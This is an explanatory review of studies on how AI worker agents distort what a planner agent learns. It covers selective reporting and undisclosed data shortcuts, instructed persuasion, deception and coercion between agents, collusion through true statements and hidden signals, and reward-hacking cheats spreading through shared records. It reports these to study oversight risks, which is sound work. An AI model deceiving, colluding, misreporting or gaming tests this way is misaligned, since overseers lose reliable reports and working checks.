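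An AI reviewer read a structured summary of each reported analysis and found no major error in 86 percent, and a majority of human experts passed 78 percent of a smaller sample. Like a planner, the reviewers could judge only the analysis they were shown, not the 99 that the agent had left out.

Miao and colleagues propose measuring selection with the m-value, the probability that a sound analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. To estimate it, they have agents with different beliefs run many analyses, log all of them and discard those with major errors. For the immigration question this left 4,392 analyses, and the middle 95 percent of their results ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. Of the results that human researchers had reported, 13.5 percent fell in the most extreme 5 percent of this distribution.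 An agent's run of a hundred analyses cost about $1.68, so a worker can search widely for little money. Checking a worker's result for selection is also fairly cheap, since the whole comparison set cost about $100.

A stated belief does not always have this effect. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used data from the same survey programme and told two agents, Claude Code and Codex, that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The agents changed their methods, but their estimates hardly moved and their conclusions shifted no more than chance would explain. The tasks may account for the difference, because Miao and colleagues required ten rounds of searching and a single final result, which gives an agent many more chances to select among results.

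When Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly asked two agents for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates barely changed. The main difference was that it stopped applying a fixed standard. Half of its original conclusions had cited a rule set in advance, such as requiring four of six results to be significant, but only two did under the new instruction. Codex's supportive conclusions rose only from 3 to 5. A planner that read Claude Code's conclusions but not its estimates would wrongly think that the evidence had reversed.

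In both studies, the pressure came from the prompt, but in practice it can also come from users. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product. The staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent recommended techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. According to Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, Asher and colleagues found that two coding agents rejected direct requests for significant results as misconduct, but searched systematically for such results when the task was presented as reporting uncertainty.

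A planner can accidentally cause selective reporting by how it words a subtask. Balani and Panda gave a model a summary of a study with a clear, genuine effect. The model described the effect correctly in all 30 responses to a neutral request, but when they asked it to look only for weaknesses, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30. The security worker in the payment example has a similar assignment. If the planner asks it only for holes in the old code, it will return only holes, and the planner may read the list as an overall verdict on the code.

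Agents also overstate findings when nobody asks them to favour a result. Chang Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents datasets of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. The agents could try many models before saying whether their forecast would beat a simple historical average. In the 110 datasets where nothing predicted returns, the agents still claimed success 16 to 44 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for a standard test that corrects for the number of predictors. Some of these false claims reflect leniency rather than selection, since the prompt set no standard of proof.

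Liu then told three of the agents to claim success only if the result would pass a 5 percent significance test that accounted for every model they had tried. False claims fell to between 0 and 3 percent, but the agents also missed more real signals. Claude Opus 5.5's detection rate for a weak but genuine predictor fell from 74 to 45 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from 59 to 6 percent. Hints from the reader also mattered. In a separate set of simulated data, GPT-6.1 Terra expected success in 34 percent of cases when told in the prompt that forecasting was very unlikely to work, and in 87 percent when told that earlier research pointed to a real signal.

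Selection can also be built into the software around a model. Research systems often run several experiments and use an automatic scoring step to choose which one to pursue or report. Good practice is to choose by results on training and validation data, and to save the test data for a final check. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments and swapped their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The swap raised the share of trials in which The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment from 0 to 49 percent. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 percent. The scoring step favoured whatever looked best on the test, so neither system needed a view about the research question to select this way. The study used 2025 models such as o3-mini, so the rates for current systems may differ.

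An AI auditor looking for selective reporting classified 53.5 percent of cases correctly when it had only the finished paper, where guessing would give 50 percent. With the logs and code as well, it classified 70 percent correctly. A planner normally gets a report equivalent to the paper, without the logs and code.

Agents don't always favour attractive results when they report. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two research projects, including the raw model calls and all the code, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped marketable early claims in favour of negative results. Two projects are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a long search doesn't always end in a flattering report.

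Even unbiased workers may disagree. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI analysts with different models and prompts test the same hypothesis on the same dataset. Their analyses varied about as widely as those of human research teams. A planner that consults only one worker sees one of the possible analyses and may not realise how much the others would differ.

### Ordinary loss in summaries

A worker that shortens its findings may drop some results more or less at random, which favours no plan. In the trial example, suppose the worker ran ten trials and picked three at random to report, and all three had passed. The planner's confidence of 80 percent would then be correct, though based on less information than the worker had. The omission would mislead the planner only if the worker left trials out because they failed.

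Few studies have measured how much information agents lose in this way. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Dexing Liu, 2026) reports that information passed from one agent to another was 87.4 percent intact on average, ranging from 70 to 100 percent. In longer chains, consistency fell to about 52 percent after five steps and 24 percent after ten. These figures warrant caution because Liu works for a company, and the paper proposes its own remedy and presents the decline as an unavoidable law of agent systems. If the figures are roughly right, layers of sub-planners such as those in Cursor's projects would lose much more information than a single report from worker to planner.

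Experimenters could test whether a worker omits facts selectively or at random by giving it equal numbers of tasks where repair is the better plan and tasks where rewriting is, then checking whether the omitted facts mostly supported one of the two plans.

Judging whether a worker omitted something deliberately requires looking at its reasoning. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by coding agents, uses two AI judges to record whether an agent's reasoning shows that it decided not to report a conflict with its instructions. The judges separately record whether the report explains the conflict clearly, discloses it partly, does not mention it or misrepresents the code. Reasoning text is imperfect evidence because a model may leave something out without writing down why.

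Many cases of selective reporting are neither fully accidental nor fully deliberate. The systems that Luo and colleagues tested sometimes used only part of the data, or made up new data, without saying so in the finished paper. In one run, the system logged faster training or prototyping as the reason, which suggests convenience rather than a wish to mislead. But the undisclosed shortcuts sometimes made the results look much better. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported perfect accuracy where deliberate errors in the data should have limited accuracy to 70 or 80 percent. A worker that regularly cut caveats to save space would similarly bias its reports toward the plan it recommends, because caveats usually count against that plan.

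## Persuasive summaries and differences in capability

A worker can include every relevant result in its report and still steer the planner by how it argues from them. Suppose the test worker in the payment example reports all 31 failures and states that 27 are in the date module. It then argues that every payment depends on dates, that faults like these usually point to deeper problems in a program's design, and that experienced engineers would not try to patch them. The planner has the facts that support repair, but a weak planner may not notice that the rest of the argument has little merit.

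A stronger worker may write more convincing arguments, and a weaker planner may be less able to notice the flaws in them. Either effect could exist without the other. Both are hard to measure because stronger models are also right more often, so a weak reader that follows a strong writer may be learning from it. The most useful experiments give the writer and reader the same information and have the writer argue for something wrong.

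### Persuasion, deception and coercion

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which one AI agent can deliberately change another's behaviour. In persuasion, the agent offers information, arguments or framings that make the target prefer the requested action, without lies or threats. In deception, it gives the target false information. In coercion, it threatens or imposes bad consequences, and the target complies to avoid them. A worker that calls the date faults a sign of decay is persuading the planner. Inventing a failed test would be deception, and threatening to report the planner to management for delay would be coercion.

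Smith and colleagues list withholding critical information to create a misleading impression as a deception technique, so selective reporting can count as deception in their scheme even if it states nothing false. They did not measure it, however. Their count of false claims excluded omissions, emphasis, and statements that the available documents neither confirmed nor contradicted. Their main results show the effect of telling a model to use one method, not of that method alone, because influencers often mixed methods. The definitions require intent, so they would exclude a worker that writes forcefully out of habit, even though it could steer a planner just as well.

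### Influence in five settings

In the first four of their five settings, Smith and colleagues tested how well six large models could influence three target models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both an influencer and a target. The fifth setting used a different set of models. In the first three settings, the influencer submitted a request that should have failed, and the target reviewed it against a written policy or research plan. One request was for a dashboard that scored employees on their workplace messages, without the required privacy assessment. Another was for code with a rounding fault that made 25 of 10,000 sampled invoices wrong by a cent. The third was for a scientific report on impulsiveness in dogs that left out a planned analysis but included a false claim that the plan had been followed.

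In the influence runs, the prompt told the influencer to do whatever it took to win approval, by persuasion, deception or coercion. The persuasion prompt forbade it to invent facts. In the baseline runs, the influencer presented the request neutrally and accepted the target's first decision, which was to approve about 8 percent of the time. The table gives the change in approval from that baseline, in percentage points:

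| Review | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | +16.2 | +36.9 | None detectable |
| Code | +27.4 | +31.4 | +13.9 |
| Research methods | +10.4 | +13.6 | +8.6 |
| All three | +18.9 | +31.2 | +5.7 |

These figures probably overstate the effect of the arguments. A baseline run ended with the target's first decision, but an influence run continued after a rejection, for up to four messages from each side. A target with a 5 percent chance of approving at every reply, regardless of what it read, would approve in 5 percent of baseline runs and in about 19 percent of runs with four replies. Real replies are not independent, but the extra chances do seem to raise the approval rate. In 153 runs, the influencer had instructions to persuade but did not argue for approval, and targets still approved about 7 percentage points more often than at baseline. A planner may face the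 same repeated pressure if a worker can repeat a rejected recommendation in its next report.

The instruction not to invent facts had limited effect. Smith and colleagues found false claims in 57 percent of the persuasion runs, compared with 3.5 percent at baseline. When they asked the influencers afterwards, the influencers admitted to false statements in about a third of those runs, and some of the other claims may have been honest mistakes. Persuasion did not depend on such claims, however. Among runs in which the influencer argued for approval without a false claim or other breach of its instructions, the increase was still 17.7 points. (This comparison is less secure than the main one, because it selects runs by how the influencer behaved.)

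Threats were the least effective. When targets rejected a request after a threat, they pointed out the coercion 80 percent of the time, and usually said it was irrelevant to the decision. A worker also seldom has a way to punish a planner. A planner that recognises open pressure may still accept a weak argument or a false claim, so its resistance to threats is little evidence of how it will handle these more likely risks.

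In the fourth setting, two assistants arranged a meeting for their users. Each could see only its own user's calendar, and each user's favourite time clashed with the other's bookings, though one compromise always existed. With persuasion, the influencer got its user's favourite time in 36 percent of runs, up from 3 percent. But another 35 percent ended with no meeting, usually because the influencer turned down the compromise, so on average its user was no better off. With deception, the influencer got the favourite time in 70 percent of runs, and only 13 percent ended without a meeting.

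The fifth setting most closely resembles a long project. Two AI researchers worked side by side and shared a forum. One of them, the influencer, had a hidden goal of drawing its partner away from its current line of research, but could do so only by posting findings and choosing how to present them. According to an AI grader that read the partner's work, the share of runs in which the partner changed direction was 21.4 percentage points higher than at baseline. The influencer rarely fabricated findings in this setting, so its influence came mostly from which findings it posted and how it framed them.

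Partners also changed direction more often in longer runs. In a pilot with one pair of models, the partner did so in 3 of 15 runs (20 percent) that lasted eight working sessions and in 64 percent of 207 runs that lasted sixteen. The influencer had a list of tactics, such as presenting its own topic as the natural next step in the partner's work. A worker that favoured rewriting could use this tactic by describing each repair as a first stage of the rewrite.

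### Which readers gave way

All six influencers in the reviews were large, capable models, so the results by pair mainly show how the targets differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest target, about as capable as its influencers, while Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini were weaker. The next table shows the average result for each target in percentage points, weighting influencers equally. It includes only runs in which the influencer followed its instructions, which for deception meant making a false claim and later admitting it. Two rows, persuasion in the methods review and deception in the privacy review, cover five influencers because the sixth had no usable runs.

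| Influence and review | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion, privacy | −1 | +23 | +30 |
| Persuasion, code | +26 | +37 | +22 |
| Persuasion, methods | +2 | +4 | +8 |
| Deception, privacy | −3 | +62 | +73 |
| Deception, code | +41 | +44 | +23 |
| Deception, methods | +3 | +23 | +10 |

In the privacy review, strong influencers swayed the weak targets a great deal and the strong target hardly at all. Each target had the policy and the feature description, so a capable one could check the influencer's claims. The instructions also asked for "reasonable interpretation", which made a less capable target easier to persuade.

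The code review did not follow this pattern. Persuasion moved Sonnet 4.6 slightly more than GPT-5.4 mini, and deception moved it nearly twice as much. The target could run security tests that exposed the fault, but the tests could not show how much the fault would matter once the code was in use. Influencers supplied that context themselves. In the deception runs, most approvals without a provable false claim rested partly on statements about the deployment that the influencer could not have known were true, such as what traffic the company's systems would admit. The target then repeated these statements as facts. A planner would have more reason to believe such statements from a worker that had inspected the system.

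A strong reader faced the same limit in the meeting negotiations. Under persuasion, Sonnet 4.6 agreed to the influencer's preferred time in 1 percent of runs, compared with 47 percent for Gemma and 62 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. Under deception, it agreed in 53 percent, because it could not see the other user's calendar. A more capable planner may therefore be much better at resisting a worker's arguments, but it can still be deceived by false statements about evidence that only the worker has seen.

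Influencers also differed in how much they swayed the target, but the differences did not follow their order of capability. In the privacy review, persuasion by Gemini 3.1 Pro raised Gemma's approval by 67 points, compared with 38 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16 for GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20 had almost no effect in that setting, but Sonnet 4.6 raised Gemma's approval by 48 points in the code review. Smith and colleagues found no consistent ranking of influencers across settings.

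In the research setting, which included weaker influencers, GPT-5.4 had as little effect as GPT-5.4 mini. Grok 4.1 Fast changed its partner's direction more than the newer Grok 4.20 did. The largest effect, over 62 points, came from Sonnet 4.6 working with another copy of itself. Sonnet 4.6 had resisted most persuasion in the privacy and methods reviews, so a model that resists persuasion as a reviewer may still be easily influenced as a collaborator.

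### Disagreements between smaller models

Smith and colleagues told their influencers to exert influence, but Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) gave their models no such instruction in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*. They had two models separately label a short text and briefly explain the label. If the labels differed, one model saw both answers and explanations and decided again. The texts came from three tasks with two possible labels each: judging whether a statement is positive, answering a common-sense question and detecting sarcasm.

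The influence score measures how much more likely the reader is to choose the other model's label after reading its message, from 0 for no change to 1 for always switching. Across seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, most pairs scored above 0.5, so models often switched from their own answer after a single short message that was not meant to persuade them.

Laustsen and colleagues compared large and small models from the same family and found that the larger models were not reliably more persuasive. When the writer and reader were different models, the small Gemma and Llama models were at least as persuasive as their larger counterparts, although the small Qwen model had little effect on the large one. The larger models' apparent advantage came mostly from cases in which a model read a message from another copy of itself.

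Influence depended more on which model read the summary than on which model wrote it. The average influence models received varied more (standard deviation 0.19) than the average influence they exerted (0.10). Gemma 3 27B was the easiest to sway, with an average score of 0.89 on sarcasm, even though it had given the same label in all ten attempts for about 98 percent of those texts. A planner that always gives the same answer when working alone may therefore still drop it as soon as a worker disagrees.

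In the main experiment, the reader saw its own earlier answer alongside the other model's. When Laustsen and colleagues removed the reader's answer, Llama's influence on Qwen 2.5 72B in the sarcasm task rose from 0.13 to 0.76, while Qwen's influence on Llama did not change. Some models, then, are much harder to influence when they can see their own earlier answer. A planner that has never examined the payment program has no earlier answer to consult when the first report arrives.

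The explanations also mattered. In sarcasm detection, GPT-OSS 20B was the most persuasive model, and its explanations averaged 23 words, compared with 7 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the two models' answers, so each saw its own answer presented as the other's. Both still gave more weight to what GPT-OSS had written. Its explanations were longer but also contained more argument, so the swap does not separate the effect of quality from that of length.

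In 7 to 15 percent of exchanges, depending on the task, the explanation instead made the reader favor its original label more strongly. This effect was stronger with smaller writers, perhaps because readers took a poor explanation as a reason to keep their original label.

Much of the movement was useful. Small readers gained more accuracy from large writers than large readers did from small ones. The exchanges helped most with sarcasm, the hardest task, but generally made sentiment judgements worse. Both models could read the short texts in full, and the models are small by current standards, so the results provide little evidence about a planner that has to rely on an hour of work it cannot see.

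### Length, repetition and authority

An earlier study, *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), separates the effect of length from that of argument. In its factual tests, the reader had first answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The writer was then told to treat a particular wrong answer as true and explain why it made sense. The study tested seven models, some of which could work with or without an explicit reasoning stage before answering.

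When the writer's reasoning was visible to the reader, the wrong answer won about 21 points more often on average. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues took one pair of 7-billion-parameter models and replaced the reasoning with other material, in most cases of the same length:

| Material sent with the argument | Reader switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The writer's own reasoning | 65.8% |
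| Empty padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| A conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning | 32.4% |

Most of the gain came from length alone. As the empty padding grew from 20 to 1,000 tokens, the share of readers' answers that switched rose from 47 to 68 percent. Repetition added less than it first seemed to, since a single conclusion sentence surrounded by padding switched about as many answers as ten copies of it, around 73 percent. Content still mattered. Including another model's reasoning made the message less convincing than including none, possibly because that reasoning conflicted with the argument.

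Workers are unlikely to send a planner random tokens, and newer models may ignore them, but a worker could easily write four paragraphs in favour of a rewrite and one in favour of repair. If the planner is sensitive to length, this imbalance could sway it even if the argument for repair is better.

Models with an optional reasoning mode also adopted the wrong answer 3 to 10 percentage points less often on factual questions when they reasoned before answering. Asking models without this option to think step by step helped only slightly. Smith and colleagues turned reasoning off for the target models in their three reviews, so a planner that reasons before deciding might resist persuasion better than their figures suggest.

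The benefit for writers depended on showing the reasoning. When a model reasoned privately and sent only its argument, the average change in its success ranged from a loss of 8.7 points to a gain of 1.7. The private case is the closer comparison because a planner normally receives only the worker's final message. These results don't support the idea that thinking harder before writing is enough to make a worker more persuasive.

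Zhao and colleagues also passed arguments along chains of three models, as happens when a sub-planner summarises a worker's report. In one chain, a wrong answer convinced the last model 54 percent of the time when it came directly from the first model, but only 20 percent of the time when a weaker model relayed it. On questions of opinion, an intermediary sometimes made the argument slightly more effective. A sub-planner may therefore weaken a worker's influence, but not reliably.

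There is less evidence about authority. Smith and colleagues found appeals to authority in 87 percent of persuasion runs, more than any other technique. They define these as citing credible experts or tying the request to legitimate higher goals, as when the test worker invokes "experienced engineers". But frequent use does not show that a technique works, and in the meeting negotiations most persuasion techniques were associated with worse outcomes for the influencer. Zhao and colleagues found that one persuaded model's internal attention concentrated on the conclusion and on confident phrases such as "makes perfect sense", though they caution that attention patterns do not establish cause. The agents in Smith and colleagues' reviews went by job titles, so those reviews did not test whether a planner defers to a report because it carries a leading model's name.

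### How far the writer's strength matters

Cheng and You provide the clearest case of stronger writers having more influence. Besides testing the effect of the reader's prior confidence, they had seven models argue for contested claims to the same reader, Llama 3.1 8B, which rated its support from 1 to 7. They also kept the most persuasive writer, DeepSeek-R1, and changed the reader. The table shows the range of average gains in support:

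| What varied | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Writer (seven models) | 0.01 to 0.23 | 0.23 to 1.27 |
| Reader (three models) | 0.23 to 1.48 | 1.06 to 1.81 |

Changing the reader made far more difference than changing the writer after one round, but after three rounds the writer mattered at least as much. This helps explain why Laustsen and colleagues, who allowed only one exchange, found that influence depended mostly on the reader. Stronger writers may need to see an objection before they can use their advantage. The ranges are only a rough guide, because Cheng and You tried more writers than readers and all three readers were small.

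Size did not explain the advantage here either. Over three rounds, Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.44 and Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.42, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.04 and DeepSeek-R1 also made a large gain. When Cheng and You trained a 3-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for persuading Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller model's gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also became more persuasive to two readers that were not used in its training, though only slightly so for one of them. This gives some support to the concern that a worker that has learned to persuade its graders in training may also persuade a planner.

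The studies disagree more about readers. Zhao and colleagues found that weaker readers were easier to persuade, while the writer's ability made less difference. Laustsen and colleagues found that a reader's size did not predict its resistance. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked factual questions whose answers the reader already knew, and a stronger model probably knows them more securely. A strong model has little extra knowledge to rely on when judging whether a seven-word remark is sarcastic. Smith and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their strongest target resisted best when documents settled the question and lost much of its advantage when they did not.

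A weak planner is therefore likely to be easier to mislead than a strong one on questions that a capable reader could check. It is less well established that a stronger worker would exploit this more successfully. The evidence for that is mixed for a single report, and better for an exchange in which the worker can answer objections. But the claims in Cheng and You's study had no agreed right answer, so their results show that stronger writers shifted the reader's view more, not that they shifted it in the wrong direction.

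### Persuasion without instructions, over a whole project

Researchers have not yet measured what happens when a much stronger worker reports to a weak planner over a whole project without being told to persuade it. The four studies cover parts of this. Laustsen and colleagues gave no instructions to persuade, but their models were small and exchanged one message. Cheng and You had DeepSeek-R1 address a far weaker 8-billion-parameter model, but they told it to persuade and stopped after three rounds. Smith and colleagues' research partners worked through sixteen sessions, but the influencer had a hidden goal throughout.

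The baseline runs do not supply the missing evidence. In the reviews, Smith and colleagues forbade the baseline influencer from arguing for its request, so those runs cannot show how often a model would do so if left alone. In the research setting, the baseline influencer pursued its own topic in good faith. The share of runs in which its partner moved towards that topic ranged from zero for some pairs to about 16 percent for the most easily led pair. Some of these moves may have been sensible responses to good results.

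None of the readers was a planner, either. A reviewer decides whether one request meets a standard and is instructed to look for faults. A planner needs its workers' help to finish the project and may have no reason to treat their reports as requests for approval. It also acts on many reports, and one wrong decision could commit the company to the rewrite, so even a low rate of unwarranted agreement could matter. If a planner had a 3 percent chance of wrongly agreeing with a worker on each decision, independently of the others, the chance of it doing so at least once in twenty decisions would be 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 percent.

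An experiment could isolate the effect of the worker's writing by giving a planner the same facts both in the worker's own summary and as a plain list shuffled by another program. The experimenters would need to know the best plan beforehand, and they would not tell the worker which plan to support. If planners chose the wrong plan more often after reading the summary, and the difference grew with the worker's capability, then the stronger worker's prose would be steering them independently of the facts it reported. Repeating the comparison over several rounds of reports and new subtasks would show whether the planner recovers from an early mistake or builds on it.

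## Coordination between workers on separate subtasks

Workers can determine the planner's choice through their reports without recommending it. Suppose the planner in the payment example is considering four options: postponing the decision, repairing only the date module, repairing everything, and rewriting. Each of its three workers sends a true report that rules out a different option, leaving only one.

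| Report | Option it removes | Missing fact that would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests fail in five modules. | Repairing the date module | 27 of the 31 failures are in that module. |
| A full repair costs $350,000 and a new program $400,000. | Repairing everything | Moving old payment records to a new program costs another $200,000. |
| The old code has a serious security hole. | Postponing | One engineer could close the hole in a day. |

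The rewrite is the only option left, although no worker argued for it. If the planner examined each report separately, it would find at most a missing detail, as in selective reporting by a single worker. Any one of the three missing facts would have given the planner an alternative, so it is left with the rewrite only because all three are missing.

*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) formalises this. A set of statements meets the paper's "local truth" condition if each statement is true on its own, and its "global lie" condition if a reader who has seen the whole set finds a false explanation more probable than the true one. In the experiments, colluding agents published only true statements about real rumours, chosen to mislead other models. They succeeded in up to 74.4 percent of cases against proprietary models and 70.6 percent against open ones. The misled models then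 passed on their conclusions in good faith, which deceived the models acting as judges more than 60 percent of the time.

These colluders were trying to deceive, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary reports would together give a false picture. Models specialised for reasoning were also more susceptible, perhaps because they do more to connect separate facts into a story. A weak planner might therefore have a slight advantage here, unlike in most of the persuasion experiments.

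Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes a related form of collusion through true public statements. Each message is harmless and correct, but the sequence carries signals between the colluding agents, so a detector that looks for hidden codes inside messages would find nothing.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose each of the three reports ends with a recommendation, and each worker picks the better plan 70 percent of the time. The planner starts with even odds between repair and rewrite, and all three workers recommend the rewrite. If they judged independently, each recommendation multiplies the odds of the rewrite being better by 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. All three multiply the odds by 2.33³ ≈ 12.7, so the planner's confidence in the rewrite should be 12.7/13.7, or 93 percent. If all three copied one judgement, they count as a single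 recommendation, and the planner's confidence should be 70 percent.

Usually the planner won't know which of these happened. Let c be the probability that all three reports rest on one judgement. The chance that the workers agree on the better plan is

0.7c + 0.343(1 − c),

and the chance that they agree on the worse one is

0.3c + 0.027(1 − c).

If c is 0.5, the planner's confidence after a unanimous recommendation should be 0.5215/(0.5215 + 0.1635), or 76 percent. Even if c is only 0.1, it should be 87 percent rather than 93. A small chance of copying matters this much because copies always agree, while three independent workers agree only 37 percent of the time. Unanimity is therefore a sign of copying, and when c is 0.1 it raises the probability of copying from 10 to 23 percent.

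Adding workers can make a planner more overconfident if it treats copies of one judgement as independent. Given ten copies of a judgement that warrants 70 percent confidence, such a planner would be 99.98 percent confident. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) concludes from a series of group experiments that current models understand in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but are not disposed to act on this unless prompted.

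### Four causes

Reports may line up because the workers make the same errors, follow the same convention, imitate one another or exchange hidden signals.

| Cause | Do workers need contact? | Do they need a common aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | No | No |
| Shared convention | No | Not necessarily |
| Imitation | Yes, for example through shared files | No |
| Hidden signals | Yes, through text that looks ordinary | Yes, or rewards that favour the same outcome |

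Workers with similar training may make the same mistakes. If all three mistake an unusual date format for corrupted data, the test worker will report damaged records, the cost worker will include the price of recovering them, and the security worker will suspect tampering. The planner then has three reasons to distrust the old program that look independent but come from the same error.

Workers that share a convention may understand the program perfectly. The convention is a rule for deciding what to recommend, such as choosing the more thorough option whenever the evidence is mixed. Each worker can follow it without knowing that the others exist. Conventions can also serve a common interest. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives the example of software agents that bid for contracts on behalf of competing suppliers. A shared convention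 about how to bid could determine who wins each round without any explicit message, and no single agent's record would look incriminating.

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. A convention could meet this definition if the workers use it to get a result that the planner would reject, but a shared misreading does not.

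The system's layout limits what can cause the workers' reports to align. If the three workers run in parallel and cannot read one another's output, only shared errors and conventions can align their first reports. Imitation and hidden signals become possible when workers share files, or when the planner quotes one worker's report in its instructions to another.

### Similar agents make similar choices

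Anthropic found similarities between agents running on the same model. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, the same name. In a fiction workshop, several agents in several runs chose the same title for their first story without guidance on the subject. When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, more than half the agents built either a program that renders images by tracing light or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

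Such habits can harm a group even if each agent's choice seems reasonable on its own. Agents that shared a system with limited capacity all began checking it up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Most of these agents were peers with the same prompt. A planner gives its workers different instructions and may use several models, which should make their reports more varied, like those of Bertran and colleagues' AI analysts. Anthropic's examples also can't be used to estimate c in the calculation above, because they show agents choosing the same title rather than making the same error. They mainly suggest that a planner should not assume the reports are independent when it sends three copies of one model to examine the same program.

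Anthropic also tested for collusion in a pricing game. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of this game, known as Bertrand competition, sellers undercut one another until the price falls to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

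The game shows that agents can coordinate without messages, but the sellers had advantages that workers often lack. They played repeatedly, saw one another's prices and had an obvious shared interest in high prices. A worker that writes one report and never sees the others' reports can't respond to them. Workers that can read a common project file over several cycles are closer to the sellers' position.

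### Lies, gaps and a chief executive

In the Anthropic experiment that most resembles a planner reading reports, one agent, the listener, could observe a world only through the reports of four scouts. It made ten to fifteen decisions about that world, such as which route to take. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener that any source might be unreliable. Because the reports partly overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the rate of lying rose, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while its stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85.

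The scouts were scripts and only one of them lied, so the experiment did not test collusion. It does show how much a reader depends on overlap between reports. Reports on tests, cost and security cover different subjects, so they may never contradict one another even if they are misleading. Overlap would also be less useful if several scouts told the same lie. Anthropic compared the listener with a rule that ignores the lying scout once two others have contradicted it. A planner with a similar rule might ignore an honest worker if two mistaken workers contradicted it.

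In another experiment, groups of four agents discussed a choice, such as whom to hire, and then voted. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts that only one member knew pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups could go wrong even if nobody lied, because members either did not mention what only they knew or did not press it once a consensus had formed.

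A planner is in some ways better placed than these groups because it can collect reports before the workers hear one another's views. If each worker included the facts that only it had, the planner would resemble the single agent with all the facts. In the payment example, the test worker left out such a fact when it didn't report that the failures were concentrated in one module.

Anthropic also tried a formal hierarchy in an experiment where groups of agents spent twelve hours building a fantasy game. One version of the prompt made a single agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The hierarchy made little difference, and the games were bad either way. However, the chief executive ran on the same model as the other agents, so the experiment doesn't show how a weak planner would manage stronger workers.

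### Imitation through a shared record

The largest study of imitation, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), consists of 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so a correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

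Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of one another's submissions, each marked "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In the first experiment, every agent who cheated wrote its own code, so a planner looking for duplicated text would not have noticed the imitation.

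Part of the effect came from the agents' beliefs about what the system would accept. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and did not read it.

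Workers also got a working method from the record, and a rejection did not erase it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers who then saw those cheats still cheated. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

An honest agent's warning in the team's chat worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when the record marked it as accepted. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference.

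Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network, with no labels on the submissions. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a cheat that spreads on one problem may not spread on the next.

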